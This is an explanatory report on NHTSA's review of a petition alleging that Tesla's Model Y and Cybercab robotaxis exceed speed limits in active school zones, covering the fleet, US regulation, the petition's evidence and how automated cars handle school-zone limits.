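# The US safety review of Tesla robotaxis over speeding in school zones

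## Tesla's robotaxis, the regulator and the October 2026 review

On 23 September 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency that sets vehicle safety standards and oversees recalls, received a petition to investigate Tesla's 2026-model robotaxis. The petitioner alleges that these self-driving taxis exceed posted speed limits in active school zones, the stretches of road near schools while a reduced limit is in force. On 9 October NHTSA opened a file on the petition, DP26010, which covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles. The file's opening document, NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), gives its purpose as deciding whether to grant or deny the petition. NHTSA had not decided by mid-October, according to a Bloomberg story carried by Claims Journal as *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026), and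 appears not to have decided by 5 December 2026. It has therefore neither begun a defect investigation into the allegation nor found a defect in the cars.

### The robotaxi service

Tesla began carrying paying passengers in Austin, Texas, on 22 June 2025, in Model Ys, the SUV it also sells to the public. It started with a dozen or so cars, according to Carrier Management (2025). It planned to avoid bad weather and difficult intersections, and it accepted no riders under 18. Most of the first passengers were investors, analysts and influencers whom Tesla had invited, and a "safety monitor" rode in the front seat. Some passengers posted videos of odd driving. *U.S. regulators are circling after Tesla's Robotaxi launch included unexpected behavior* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) described one car that entered a lane for oncoming traffic and then crossed a double yellow line, and another that braked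 hard after passing stopped police vehicles that were not in its way. Another video appeared to show a car speeding. NHTSA contacted Tesla the day after the launch.

Little of what Tesla told NHTSA is public. The agency's Office of Defects Investigation (ODI) examines complaints and petitions and investigates possible safety defects. On 1 July 2025 its director wrote to Tesla with questions about the service, including the size of its fleet. Tesla answered in meetings about a month later and asked NHTSA to keep the answers confidential, according to Bloomberg's *NHTSA Staff Sought Ride in Tesla Robotaxi in Austin Last Month* (2025).

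The service stayed small for most of its first year and then spread quickly. In its first-quarter report to investors, Tesla (2026) announced that it had launched "unsupervised" rides, with no human overseeing the car, in Dallas and Houston in April 2026. Miami, Orlando and Tampa followed in July, according to Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026). On 3 September Tesla opened commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, a two-seat car without a steering wheel or pedals. Kothari reports in *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas* that by 19 November the Cybercab had reached Dallas, and Model Ys were also picking up riders in Fort Worth and San Antonio. Kothari attributes the concentration in Texas and Florida to fewer regulatory obstacles in those states.

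Human staff still ride in some of the cars. In the San Francisco Bay Area, a driver supervises the vehicle because California's rules require it. Tesla's July report to investors lists that area as "Safety Driver" and the cities in Texas and Florida as "Ramping Unsupervised". The word "Ramping" doesn't make clear how many trips in those cities still had a monitor on board. Bloomberg's October story also mentioned safety monitors "in some instances" but didn't name the places.

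The size of the fleet is also uncertain, since Tesla does not publish it. In *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, Lambert (2026) treated NHTSA's figure of 1,000 as the first federal figure for the fleet but doubted that all of those cars were carrying passengers. Volunteer trackers had counted only a few dozen active cars across Austin, Dallas and Houston as recently as June, and Lambert suspected that the agency was relying on Texas vehicle records. The figure also looks rough because NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), which opened a separate file on 3 September, gives the same estimate for the Cybercab alone, on a day when Tesla had put only "a small number" of them into service. In *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*, Hale (2026) reported that the Texas register held 1,107 Cybercabs by late November and that riders had logged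 518 of them on the road. Riders will have missed some cars, so the number of working Cybercabs in the state was probably between those two figures.

The robotaxis had covered nearly 3.2 million kilometres (about 2 million miles) without a driver by the end of September 2026, an eightfold increase on the previous quarter, according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”* (苏, 2026), a Chinese-language report on Tesla's results. Most of that driving must have taken place between July and September. Schools in Texas and Florida are on holiday in July and for part of August, so the cars had probably encountered active school zones on relatively few days before the petition arrived.

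### Driverless cars and driver assistance

Tesla also sells private owners a driver-assistance product called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which is easy to confuse with the robotaxi. The software can steer, brake and accelerate, but a human driver must supervise it and remains responsible for the car. Tesla states in a footnote, "Active driver supervision required; does not make the vehicle autonomous".

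An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that together do all the driving under specified conditions, such as on certain streets or in certain weather, with no human driver supervising. The school-zone petition concerns robotaxis with the ADS engaged. Quiroz-Gutierrez described the robotaxi software at the Austin launch as an "unsupervised" version of Full Self-Driving, the product private owners already have.

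The difference affects whether anyone in the car can correct its speed. Suppose the limit on a road drops from 35 to 20 mph while children are arriving at school, and the software misses the change. In a private Tesla, the driver can notice the sign and brake. An unsupervised Model Y still has pedals, but nobody is driving. According to NHTSA, the Cybercab has no brake pedal, gas pedal, steering wheel or mirrors, so a passenger has no pedal to press. The same mistake could also recur in every car that runs the same software on that street, whereas one inattentive driver affects one car.

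The distinction also limits what the October file covers. Tesla's July report states that its Bay Area service uses Full Self-Driving (Supervised), so those cars appear to fall outside a petition about the ADS. Privately owned Teslas, which are far more numerous, also fall outside it. Full Self-Driving had 1.74 million active subscriptions in the third quarter of 2026, as 苏 reported. NHTSA has handled that product separately. In June 2025 it was investigating 2.4 million vehicles with the technology after four reported collisions in reduced visibility, including a fatal crash in 2023, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Contacts Tesla on Robotaxi Issues Seen in Online Videos* (2025). Because the two products share an origin, a fault in owners' cars is a reason to check the robotaxis for the same fault, but it does not establish that they have it.

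Private buyers may soon own driverless Teslas. In mid-November the company began offering the Cybercab to a limited group of buyers (AFP, *Tesla opens Cybercab sales to 'select customers'*, 2026). Chief executive Elon Musk told shareholders on 3 December that Tesla would sell "a few" that month, although it had not finished the software that private ownership requires (Levin, *Tesla Will Sell 'A Few' Cybercabs This Month, Elon Musk Says*). The car costs $29,990 and needs a $299-a-month subscription to drive. Its owner will be no more able to brake near a school than a taxi passenger is.

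### How the United States regulates vehicles

In Europe an authority approves a new car model before it goes on sale. The United States relies on self-certification. NHTSA writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which set performance requirements for such things as brakes, lights and mirrors, and each manufacturer certifies that its own vehicles meet them. NHTSA describes its part as oversight: it investigates when a certified vehicle appears not to comply. The agency told Quiroz-Gutierrez in 2025 that it does not "preapprove new technologies or vehicle systems". (The same article has NHTSA itself certifying vehicles, which is a slip.)

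US carmakers certify their own vehicles, so Tesla could put the Cybercab, which has no pedals, into service while the regulator still had questions about it. Tesla certified that the car meets every standard that applies to it. According to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken*, Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox made a similar claim for its vehicle in 2022, spent about two years in a standoff with NHTSA, and then sought an exemption, which caps its production at 2,500 vehicles a year. Tesla has not sought an exemption for the Cybercab, and NHTSA is auditing the certification.

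A car that meets all the standards can still have a safety defect, meaning a flaw in its design, construction or performance that creates an unreasonable risk of accidents, or of death or injury in one. The school-zone petition alleges a defect of this kind. NHTSA deals with defects after vehicles are on the road, mainly through investigations by ODI. If there is a safety defect, the manufacturer must recall the affected vehicles, which means notifying the owners and the regulator and remedying the problem.

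A recall for faulty software may be carried out through a remote update, but the manufacturer must still notify NHTSA of the safety defect. Tesla once sent its cars an update that improved how Autopilot, its older driver-assistance system, responded to stationary emergency vehicles. Teslarati reported that NHTSA then reminded the company that manufacturers have five days to notify the agency after identifying a safety defect, and asked whether Tesla intended to file a recall. The same issue would arise if Tesla changed how its robotaxis behave in school zones while the petition was pending. The change might solve the problem, but Tesla would still have to report the earlier behaviour if it was a safety defect.

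Any interested person can file a defect petition, a formal request for NHTSA to look into an alleged safety defect. At this stage, the agency decides whether to grant or deny the petition. If it grants the petition, it opens a defect investigation to determine whether the defect exists, which can end in a recall.

Some headlines have blurred this difference by announcing a "probe" of Tesla. The NHTSA form that opened the petition file is also confusing, because it has "Investigation" printed above the number DP26010. Lambert more accurately called the matter a petition and not yet an investigation, and put the agency's 120-day deadline for an answer at around 21 January 2027.

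### Timeline, June 2025 to December 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 22 June 2025 | Tesla starts a limited paid service in Austin with a dozen or so cars | Carrier Management |
| 23 June 2025 | NHTSA contacts Tesla about videos from the launch | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| 1 July 2025 | The director of ODI writes to Tesla with questions about the service | Bloomberg |
| April 2026 | Unsupervised rides begin in Dallas and Houston | Tesla |
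| July 2026 | Unsupervised rides begin in Miami, Orlando and Tampa | Tesla |
| 3 September 2026 | Commercial Cybercab service begins in Austin; NHTSA opens its certification audit | NHTSA |
| 23 September 2026 | NHTSA receives the school-zone petition | NHTSA |
| 9 October 2026 | ODI opens DP26010 to evaluate the petition | NHTSA |
| Mid-November 2026 | Tesla opens Cybercab sales to selected customers | AFP |
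| 19 November 2026 | Kothari reports the Cybercab's arrival in Dallas | Kothari |
| 3 December 2026 | Musk tells shareholders that Tesla will sell "a few" Cybercabs in December | Levin |

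## What the petition alleges and what evidence supports it

Little about the allegation is public, and most of it comes from the one-page document NHTSA used to open the file. Claims Journal reported that the document appeared on the agency's website on 12 October. *特斯拉自駕計程車疑校區超速 美安全機構啟動審查* (方, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of foreign news coverage, reported that an anonymous person had submitted the petition with three videos attached. NHTSA may know who the petitioner is, since it removes personal details from the complaints it publishes.

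### The opening document

The form's subject line, "Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones", reads like a finding because it lacks the word "alleged", but the problem description attributes the claim to the petition. NHTSA does not state how far over the limit the cars allegedly went, how often, in which city or on what dates.

The page lists the model year 2026 Tesla Robotaxi, in its Model Y and Cybercab versions, with an estimated population of 1,000 vehicles. The summary limits the allegation to cars with the automated driving system (ADS) engaged, so the petitioner is blaming the software. A Model Y that speeds past a school with a Tesla employee driving would not support the claim. According to the summary, the petitioner provided three links to video footage.

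NHTSA's table of incident reports by origin lists four in total, one under ODI and three under "Other", which the agency explains as "Social Media Reports Included in the Petition". It lists none from the manufacturer and none from early warning reports, the data on injury claims and field problems that carmakers regularly send to the agency. NHTSA also entered zeros for crashes and fires, injuries, and deaths.

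Those zeros are weak evidence that the cars are safe near schools. They appear to cover only reports of this alleged problem, not the crash record of the whole robotaxi service. If a car speeds past a school and hits nobody, no one has a reason to file an injury claim, so the early warning columns would probably show zeros even if the cars sped often.

Four reports is a small number, but one would expect few from a new service with few cars, whether or not it has a problem. By comparison, NHTSA counted 58 reports when it opened an investigation in 2025 into traffic violations by Teslas using Full Self-Driving. In 22 of them, a car had allegedly entered the opposing lanes, crossed a double yellow line or tried to turn the wrong way into a road. That investigation covered a far larger fleet, which had been on the road for longer.

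### Four reports, perhaps three events

The three reports under "Other" are almost certainly the three videos. The single report in the ODI column is harder to identify. IT之家's *特斯拉自动驾驶出租车因学区超速遭NHTSA调查，涉及约1000台车辆* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, describes it as a formal complaint to the agency, which may be the petition itself. If so, NHTSA has counted both the petitioner's letter and the clips that came with it, and the file contains three events at most. The same news report describes NHTSA as "confirming" four incidents, which is too strong because the agency has only counted them.

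An older Tesla file supports this reading. In 2023 NHTSA began reviewing a petition alleging that a defect in Tesla's cars could lead drivers to press the wrong pedal. NHTSA's *Defect Petition Interlock Request* (2026), which closed the review, covers 2,259,157 vehicles but lists only one incident, also in the ODI column, with no crash or injury. The petition made a general allegation about the cars' design, so the single entry is more likely to be the petition itself than an event on the road.

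The petition's reference number also suggests that it entered the same database as ordinary complaints, where a count of complaints about school zones would include it. NHTSA filed the petition under ODI number 11766676, and ordinary complaints also get ODI numbers. Two examples appear on vindecoder.site, which republishes the agency's complaint data: *NHTSA ODI #11696190* (2025), dated 28 October 2025, and *NHTSA ODI #11723941* (2026), dated 12 March 2026. The numbers rose by 27,751 in those 135 days, or about 206 a day. At that pace, they would have reached roughly 11,764,000 on 23 September, when the petition arrived. The petition's actual number is about 2,700 higher, a difference of 13 days' worth of complaints.

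There is also no other obvious candidate for the complaint NHTSA counted here. By June 2026, NHTSA's data contained just one complaint about the 2026 Robotaxi version of the Model Y, according to *2026 TESLA ROBOTAXI (MODEL Y)*, a page on another site that republishes the agency's data. The complainant described clips of a car in Austin crossing a double yellow line, and of the same or a related car reaching about 39 mph in a 30 mph zone. The complaint doesn't mention a school, so it is unlikely to be the one NHTSA counted.

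This is still an inference, because somebody else could have complained about a school zone between June and October, in which case the file would contain a fourth event. The petition's text, or a search of the complaint database for that period, would show whether that happened. Even a separate complaint might not come from a witness, since the person who filed the Austin complaint also seems to have relied on clips.

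### The petition text and the videos

NHTSA refers readers to its website for the petition, under its ODI number, but searches found neither the petition's text nor the three videos. It is therefore unknown where and when each clip was filmed, which model it shows, how fast the car was going, what speed limit was in force, and whether the school zone was active. The petition covers both the Model Y and the Cybercab, but the petitioner may not have had footage of both.

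Commercial service with the Cybercab began on 3 September, so any clip of a paying passenger's ride in one must come from the 20 days before the petition arrived, about 14 of which were school days. Saleem's *NHTSA Has Reportedly Approached Tesla As Its Robotaxis Violated Lane Discipline* describes a clip from the Austin launch in June 2025 that shows a robotaxi going 35 mph in a 30 mph zone. Clips from that launch are unlikely to be among the three, because schools in Austin were on summer holiday.

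### What a video can prove

To support the allegation, a clip has to show that the car was a Tesla robotaxi driving itself, how fast it was going, and that the speed limit there was lower at the time. A Cybercab is easy to recognise, but a robotaxi Model Y can easily be mistaken for a private one, so footage from the pavement would need to show its markings or an empty driver's seat.

The easiest way to establish a car's speed is for a passenger to film a screen that displays it. Tesla would find the figure hard to dispute because it comes from the car's own measurements. If the screen also shows a speed limit, the clip may help explain why the car was speeding. When a car is doing 35 mph in a 20 mph school zone, a displayed limit of 35 means it
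 probably missed the school-zone limit, while a displayed limit of 20 means it had the right limit and exceeded it.

If no screen shows the car's speed, a viewer can work it out from landmarks and the timing of the video's frames. Suppose a bystander films a robotaxi passing two lamp posts 88 feet apart. The video runs at 30 frames per second, and the front wheel takes 60 frames to travel between the posts. That is two seconds, so the car averaged 44 feet per second, or 30 mph. At 20 mph it would have taken three seconds, or 90 frames.

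Small measurement errors matter only when the car's speed is close to the limit. If the frame count in this example is off by up to two and the distance by up to four feet, the speed still lies between about 28 and 32 mph, far above a limit of 20. For a car travelling at 21 mph, the same errors give a range of roughly 19.5 to 22.5 mph, so the clip could not prove that it was speeding. The video itself can introduce larger errors, because social media platforms compress footage and may drop frames, and whoever posts a clip can speed it up. An investigator would therefore want the original recording.

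A clip also has to show that the reduced limit applied. Many school zones have a beacon that flashes while the lower limit is in force, and one that shows the beacon flashing as the car passes is good evidence. Other zones have signs that list hours, so the viewer needs to know when the car passed. The time of posting doesn't settle this, because a passenger may upload a clip hours or days later. If the listed hours end at 8:45 a.m., a car going 30 mph is speeding at 8:40 but may be driving legally at 8:50. The viewer also needs to know the date, because the zone may be inactive on a school holiday.

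A clip of two or three seconds might also be too short to show whether the car responded to the speed limit. A car that enters the zone at 28 mph and slows to 20 within a few seconds has broken the limit but responded to it, while one that holds 35 mph past the school gate has not responded.

### Why three clips give no rate

If the clips are genuine and meet these tests, they prove that the cars can speed in active school zones, but not how often they do. Calculating a rate requires the total number of times robotaxis drove through active school zones, which is not in the opening document. Three violations in 30 passes would be a rate of 10 per cent and an obvious problem, while three in 30,000 would be a rate of 0.01 per cent.

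The petitioner also chose these clips because they appear to show speeding. Passengers have little reason to post a ride in which the car slowed down as it should, so violations will be more common in online videos than in ordinary trips. But the total number of violations could be much higher than three, because most rides never appear online and a passenger looking at a phone may not notice a school beacon.

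The three clips could still be stronger evidence than three clips of human drivers, because the robotaxis share their software. If the clips showed different cars making the same mistake at the same school on different days, they would suggest a recurring fault there. NHTSA used similar reasoning in its 2025 investigation of Full Self-Driving, when it treated one type of violation as potentially repeatable because several incidents had occurred at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland. NHTSA understood that Tesla had since acted to fix the problem there. Clips from three different schools would suggest a wider problem, although each could have a local explanation, such as a hidden sign. The locations are unknown, so the clips don't yet support either conclusion.

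### How many cars the file covers

The population figure in a defect file is meant to count the vehicles that could have the alleged defect, whether or not they are in use. The 1,000 figure is a poor guide even to that, because NHTSA had given the same number for Cybercabs alone in September. Unless the service has very few Model Ys, at least one of the estimates is wrong or very heavily rounded. NHTSA gave an exact number for more than two million cars in the wrong-pedal file, but it probably did not yet have a production count from Tesla when it opened the robotaxi file.

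The number of cars in service was lower still, as the available counts suggest:

| Date | Number | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | A few dozen | Active robotaxis seen by volunteers in Austin, Dallas and Houston | Lambert |
| 3 September 2026 | 1,000 (estimated) | Cybercabs | NHTSA |
| 9 October 2026 | 1,000 (estimated) | Model Y and Cybercab robotaxis | NHTSA |
| Mid-October 2026 | 300 | Cybercabs operating in Austin, according to Tesla | IT之家 |
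| Late November 2026 | 1,107 | Cybercabs on the Texas register | Hale |
| Late November 2026 | 518 | Cybercabs that riders had logged on the road | Hale |

Tesla's figure of 300 is the closest in time to the opening of the file. It is a partial count that excludes Model Ys and every city but Austin, but it is consistent with Lambert's suspicion that many of the 1,000 cars were not yet carrying passengers. Lambert's guess that NHTSA relied on Texas vehicle records is also plausible, since the November register listed a similar number of Cybercabs. The working fleet was probably smaller when the clips were filmed, in September or earlier, than in October, because Tesla had told NHTSA that it would expand the Cybercab service gradually.

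Whether the software has a fault does not depend on whether 300 or 1,000 cars are in use. The number in use does affect how many schools the cars pass each day, and so how much harm a fault could do. Dividing the four reports by the 1,000 vehicles would not give a reliable rate (0.4 per cent), because the reports cover only events that people happened to post, and some of the vehicles may have been parked.

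### Tesla's response

Claims Journal reported that Tesla did not immediately respond to Bloomberg's request for comment in October, and the company appears not to have addressed the allegation publicly since. Its silence is not evidence for or against the allegation. Tesla may still answer NHTSA, but in 2025 it claimed confidentiality for its answers about the robotaxis, according to Insurance Journal. If it does so again, the public may not learn whether Tesla disputes the speeds in the videos, or accepts them and argues that the reduced limits were not in force.

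## How an automated car recognises an active school zone and sets its speed

An ordinary speed limit sign shows one number that applies all day. In a school zone, a human driver or an automated car must also work out whether the lower limit is in force and where it ends. A mistake at almost any step can leave the automated car speeding past a school.

### How Texas and Austin mark a school zone

Texas has no single speed limit for school zones. Under the Texas Transportation Code, cities set the limits on their own streets after an engineering and traffic investigation. The code defines a "school crossing zone" as a reduced-speed zone that a local authority designates to help children cross the street on their way to or from school. The definition applies only while the reduced limit is in effect, so a block can be a school zone at 8 a.m. but not at noon. In Austin the reduced limit is commonly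 20 mph, often on streets where the usual limit is 30 or 35 mph.

The signs follow the federal Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices, of which Texas has its own edition. A typical school sign has a yellow-green "School" panel at the top, the speed limit in the middle and the condition underneath. The condition usually takes one of these forms:

| Condition on the sign | When the lower limit applies | What a car has to know |
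|---|---|---|
| "When flashing" | While the yellow beacons on the sign are flashing | Whether the lamps are flashing |
| Listed hours | During those hours, usually on school days only | The time, the date and the school calendar |
| "When children are present" | While children are at or near the road | Whether the people nearby are children, and whether they count as present |

Many Austin schools have flashing beacons. These are the easiest of these signals for a car with cameras to interpret, because whoever programs the beacon has already accounted for the school calendar. A dark beacon is harder to interpret, since school may be out or the battery may have died. If a "when flashing" beacon fails to flash, the reduced limit does not apply, so a car that passes at 35 mph breaks no school-zone limit even if children are crossing.

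A sign reading "End School Zone" or "End School Speed Limit" marks where the reduced limit ends. Faster roads may also have a sign some distance before the zone, warning of the reduced limit.

### From the sign to the right speed

An automated car has to find the sign, read it, decide whether it applies, compare it with any stored map, slow down in time and stay slow until the zone ends. The car's software may not handle these tasks separately.

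Finding the sign is hard because the car has little time. At 35 mph it covers 51 feet every second. If its cameras can make out the sign from 250 feet away, it has about five seconds before it reaches the zone, and a delivery van or an overgrown tree can hide the sign that whole time. A car that turns in from a side street, or a taxi that picks up a passenger halfway along the zone, may never pass the sign.

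The car then has to read both the speed limit on the sign and the condition for when it applies. The condition is in smaller lettering, so the car may be able to read "20" well before it can read "when flashing". If it ignores the condition, it will either drive at 20 mph all day, which is slow but legal, or disregard the sign and speed whenever the zone is active.

An automated car has to compare camera frames over a second or more to tell whether a school zone beacon is flashing. The federal manual has beacons flash 50 to 60 times a minute, with the lamp lit for between half and two-thirds of each cycle. Each lamp is therefore dark for roughly 0.3 to 0.6 seconds at a time, so a single frame can catch it unlit. The car also has to distinguish a flashing lamp from sunlight glinting off a lens. Where the sign lists hours instead, an incorrect calendar is the more likely cause of speeding.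 If a school uses a planned holiday to make up a day lost to bad weather, a car with the original calendar would drive through without slowing down.

A cautious designer could have the car assume that the zone is active whenever it is unsure. This adds only about 19 seconds in a quarter-mile zone, which takes 45 seconds to cross at 20 mph and about 26 seconds at 35 mph. But driving at 20 mph in the evening, when no children are around, annoys drivers behind who expect to go 35 and may lead them to overtake.

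If the car also has a map, the map's speed limit may differ from the one the camera reads, such as 35 mph on the map and 20 on the sign. The map may be out of date, or the camera may have misread the sign or picked up one meant for another road. If the camera is right but the software uses the map's limit, the car will speed.

Late braking is a simpler failure. Slowing from 35 to 20 mph at a gentle 5 feet per second squared takes 4.4 seconds and about 177 feet. A car that starts to brake 100 feet before the sign will still be doing about 28 mph when it enters the zone. One that starts at the sign will be over the limit for the first 177 feet, which may include the crossing. Braking twice as hard would halve the distance but be less comfortable for passengers.

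Finally, the car has to keep to the lower limit until the zone ends. It might speed up early because it sees a 35 mph sign on a side street, or because its software stops applying the school-zone limit after a junction or a stop. The zone may also become active while the car is already inside it. For example, a car that passes a beacon at 7:14, before it starts flashing, and then waits two minutes for a passenger may have no beacon in view when the lower limit starts at 7:15.

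### Cameras and stored maps

Cameras show the street as it is now, so they can detect a beacon flashing outside its normal hours or a sign put up yesterday. But they need a clear view, and they can't detect a sign that the car never passed.

A map still works when fog or a truck hides the sign, and it lets a car start braking before the sign comes into view. It can also give the zone's exact start and end. But somebody has to keep it up to date, because a zone's hours may change every school year even though its location rarely does. A map that holds only one speed limit for each road also can't represent a school zone properly.

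A map can show the car in advance where a school zone starts and ends, and the cameras can check whether the beacon is flashing. If the two conflict, choosing the lower limit avoids most speeding, but the car will sometimes drive more slowly than it needs to. A company that wants its taxis to keep up with traffic may therefore prefer another rule.

Data on how fast people usually drive is a poor guide to a school-zone speed limit. A zone that is active for two hours a day on 180 school days is active for 360 hours a year, about 4 per cent of the time. Unless the data separates those hours from the rest, it will mostly reflect drivers legally doing 35 mph when the zone was inactive.

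### What Tesla has disclosed

Most of what Tesla has published is about the supervised product it sells to private owners. *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a chapter of Tesla's US owner's manual, lists what determines the car's speed: the speed profile the driver selects, navigation data, historical data from other Teslas, the speed of other vehicles and posted speed limits. The system relies mainly on cameras, but Tesla tells owners to keep their maps current because recent map data makes the system more accurate.

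The posted limit is one of several factors that influence the car's speed. Tesla does not explain how the software weighs them, or whether the historical data separates school hours from the rest of the day. If it doesn't, that data would tend to raise the car's speed near schools.

The driver can choose among five profiles. In Sloth, the default, the car drives under the speed limit, or "at or below the speed limit" in another edition of Tesla's manual. Chill keeps to slower lanes, and Standard drives at "normal speed" and adjusts to the flow of traffic. Hurry is faster, and Mad Max is faster still. Sloth is the only profile in which Tesla promises that the car will stay within the limit. A reviewer who tried version 14.1.4 reached the same conclusion in *Tesla's FSD no longer lets drivers set their own speed* (Larry's World).

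Drivers used to have more direct control over the car's speed. An earlier edition of Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* describes a "Max Speed Offset", the percentage by which the car could exceed the detected limit if necessary. Tesla later changed the scroll wheel on the steering wheel to select a profile instead of an exact offset, according to release notes reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2025.32.8.20*. The notes also state that more assertive profiles have a higher maximum speed and that the system's chosen speed may differ from the limit.

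Tesla gave European regulators a fuller account in *Article 39*, the evidence it compiled for EU approval of the supervised system. *Article 39* describes a neural network that learned to drive by imitating good human driving. It also asks for permission to let the car exceed the detected speed limit when surrounding traffic is going faster. A feature called "vision max speed" raises the car's maximum above that limit. Tesla's reason is that the system sometimes gets the limit wrong, and a car that obeyed a mistakenly low limit would be much slower than the traffic around it.

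That reasoning could lead a car to speed in a school zone. When the limit drops from 35 to 20 mph and other drivers ignore it, the car detects a limit far below the speed of traffic, much as it would if it had misread a 35 sign as 20. Software that corrects for a misread sign might also override the real school-zone limit. This is an inference from Tesla's description, and Tesla may well have an exception for school zones that isn't mentioned there.

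To support its request, Tesla examined 708 randomly selected moments when a car in its European test fleet was exceeding the detected speed limit. After it removed the slowest cases, 680 were left. The Tesla was going faster than the median of nearby traffic in only 12 of them, and in none of those 12 was it faster than the fastest car. These results show that the cars keep pace with traffic, but they can't show that the cars obey limits, since Tesla only sampled moments when they were exceeding the detected one. Every sample also had another vehicle nearby, so the study doesn't cover how the cars behave on an empty street.

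Tesla appears not to have published which speed profile its robotaxis use, if any, or whether vision max speed works in them. The manual is for cars with a driver, so its instructions for choosing Hurry aren't meant for robotaxi passengers. Tesla could have fixed every robotaxi to a profile like Sloth, in which case a robotaxi would speed only if it had the limit wrong. It could also have chosen a setting closer to Standard so that robotaxis don't hold up traffic, and a robotaxi might then recognise a 20 mph limit and still exceed it by design.

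### Speeding in the launch videos

The only well-described footage of a robotaxi over the limit is a clip from the June 2025 launch, which shows a car doing 35 mph in a 30 mph zone. Benzinga's *Tesla Robotaxi Faces NHTSA Scrutiny Over Traffic Violations During Austin Launch* attributes the clip to Sawyer Merritt, an influencer who posts about Tesla, and reports that a roadside sign gave the limit.

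Driving five miles an hour over the limit is ordinary for a human in Texas, and a car that learned from human drivers and matches their speed would be expected to do the same. A misread sign or an old map could also explain the car's speed, and the clip alone doesn't show which explanation is right. Because the 30 mph limit applied all day, the clip also doesn't show how the car handles beacons or school hours.

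NHTSA contacted Tesla about the launch videos as part of its routine response to reports of questionable driving by automated systems, according to Insurance Journal. On the same day, Tesla told the agency that its answers to earlier safety questions about the service were confidential business information. Those questions covered driving in poor weather, among other things, and Tesla had answered them before the launch, according to Fortune (2025), so the answers can't include an explanation of the videos.

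Tesla's confidential answers to NHTSA's letter of 1 July 2025 may explain why the car was doing 35 mph, and that explanation could help with the school-zone petition. Bloomberg reported that no public version of the answers was available.

### The Belgian test

The most detailed independent test of how Tesla's software handles low speed limits comes from Brussels. Johanna.be, a Belgian nonprofit that campaigns for pedestrian and cyclist safety, drove a Model 3 about 400 kilometres with the supervised system over three days in July 2026. It published the results in September, around the time the school-zone petition reached NHTSA.

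Carscoops' *Belgian Test Finds Tesla FSD Speeding And Trying To Pass Cyclists Illegally* (2026) reports that the car ran version 14.2.2.6 in the Standard profile. The testers set the speed offset to zero and switched off the "contextual maximum speed", which, judging by its name, probably lets the car exceed the limit to suit traffic. So they had not asked the car to speed, although they had not chosen the most cautious profile either.

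The car broke the speed limit on 16 of 29 road segments limited to 30 km/h (19 mph) and in 5 of 12 residential "home zones" limited to 20 km/h. On those 16 segments, its highest speeds averaged 44 km/h (27 mph), which some reports wrongly present as its average speed. The speeds were higher still in free-flowing traffic, according to johanna.be's *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026), so the car wasn't only keeping up with other drivers.

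On about 90 per cent of the 30 km/h segments, the car's screen showed a speed limit that was too high. The Belgian safety group compared this to a passenger who keeps telling the driver that the limit is 50, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026), a Reuters story. Yet the car had often read the sign correctly, and in some cases the screen briefly showed the 30 km/h sign before going back to 50.

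The cameras found the sign and the software read the number, so the error came afterwards and "misreads" is not quite the right word. The software may have used the limit from an old map instead of the one on the sign. Brussels made 30 km/h its default limit in January 2021, and the usual limit before that was 50, so outdated map data would produce this display. The software may also have treated the sign as applying to a short stretch of road, when in Belgium a zone sign applies until another sign ends it. Either fault would matter in an American school zone, where the car also has to accept a temporary lower limit and keep applying it.

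The wrong limit can't fully explain the car's speed. It appeared on the car's screen on about 26 of the 29 segments, but the car sped on only 16. So on at least ten segments, the car displayed too high a limit and still stayed within the real one. Traffic, narrow streets or speed bumps may have slowed it, or the neural network may have set a lower speed to suit the street.

The test was limited to one car and one version of the software, on roads that an advocacy group selected. Even if the group had picked its 29 segments at random, the sample is so small that the true rate of speeding could plausibly be anywhere between about 38 and 72 per cent, though even the low end is a lot of speeding. The group also published video clips and credited the car with being cautious and courteous around pedestrians and cyclists, which makes it harder to dismiss the report as a campaign against Tesla.

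Tesla did not respond to Reuters. Earlier in September it had released a study which found that cars using the system match the traffic around them and don't speed excessively. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, which had approved the system in April, said it would consider the report but had to evaluate all the information thoroughly before drawing conclusions. A spokesman for the Flemish transport ministry called Tesla's system "a learning system" and said that the driver "remains 100% responsible".

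### Limits that change with the time of day

Zheng (2026), in *We took a self‑driving car on the road for 100 days*, comes closer to the problem at American schools than the Belgian group, which chose low-speed streets and did not set out to test speed limits that switch on and off. Zheng, a professor of civil engineering at the University of Queensland, and his colleagues used a supervised Model Y every day for more than 100 days on Australian roads. They recorded over 500 events in which the driver had to intervene or the system showed an important limitation.

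Time-restricted speed limits, such as those in school zones, were among the worst problems, and the team had to intervene more than 90 per cent of the time. Once, the car slowed to the school limit in the evening, long after school had ended. It had evidently read the number on the sign but misjudged when the limit applied. If it had made the same mistake in the morning, it would have been speeding.

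Zheng doesn't report how many school zones the car passed, how far over the limit it was, or how long the drivers waited before stepping in. A careful driver might brake when the car was just about to slow down by itself, and that would still count as an intervention. But drivers would have to be very impatient to intervene nine times out of ten if the system worked.

By contrast, Tesla reports in the European evidence that the supervised system passed 649 of 652 school-zone tests, or 99.5 per cent. The tests took place between June and November 2025 on fixed routes in six cities, with a trained safety driver on board. The driver was supposed to take over to prevent danger or a breach of traffic law, and the system passed if the driver did not take over.

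Two things may explain the gap. Tesla did not publish the speeds at which the cars passed the schools, so a driver who let the car go slightly over the limit would have recorded a pass. Tesla also doesn't say whether the limits in those zones depended on the time of day. If they applied all day, the test did not check whether the car could tell when a limit was in force, which it failed to do in Queensland.

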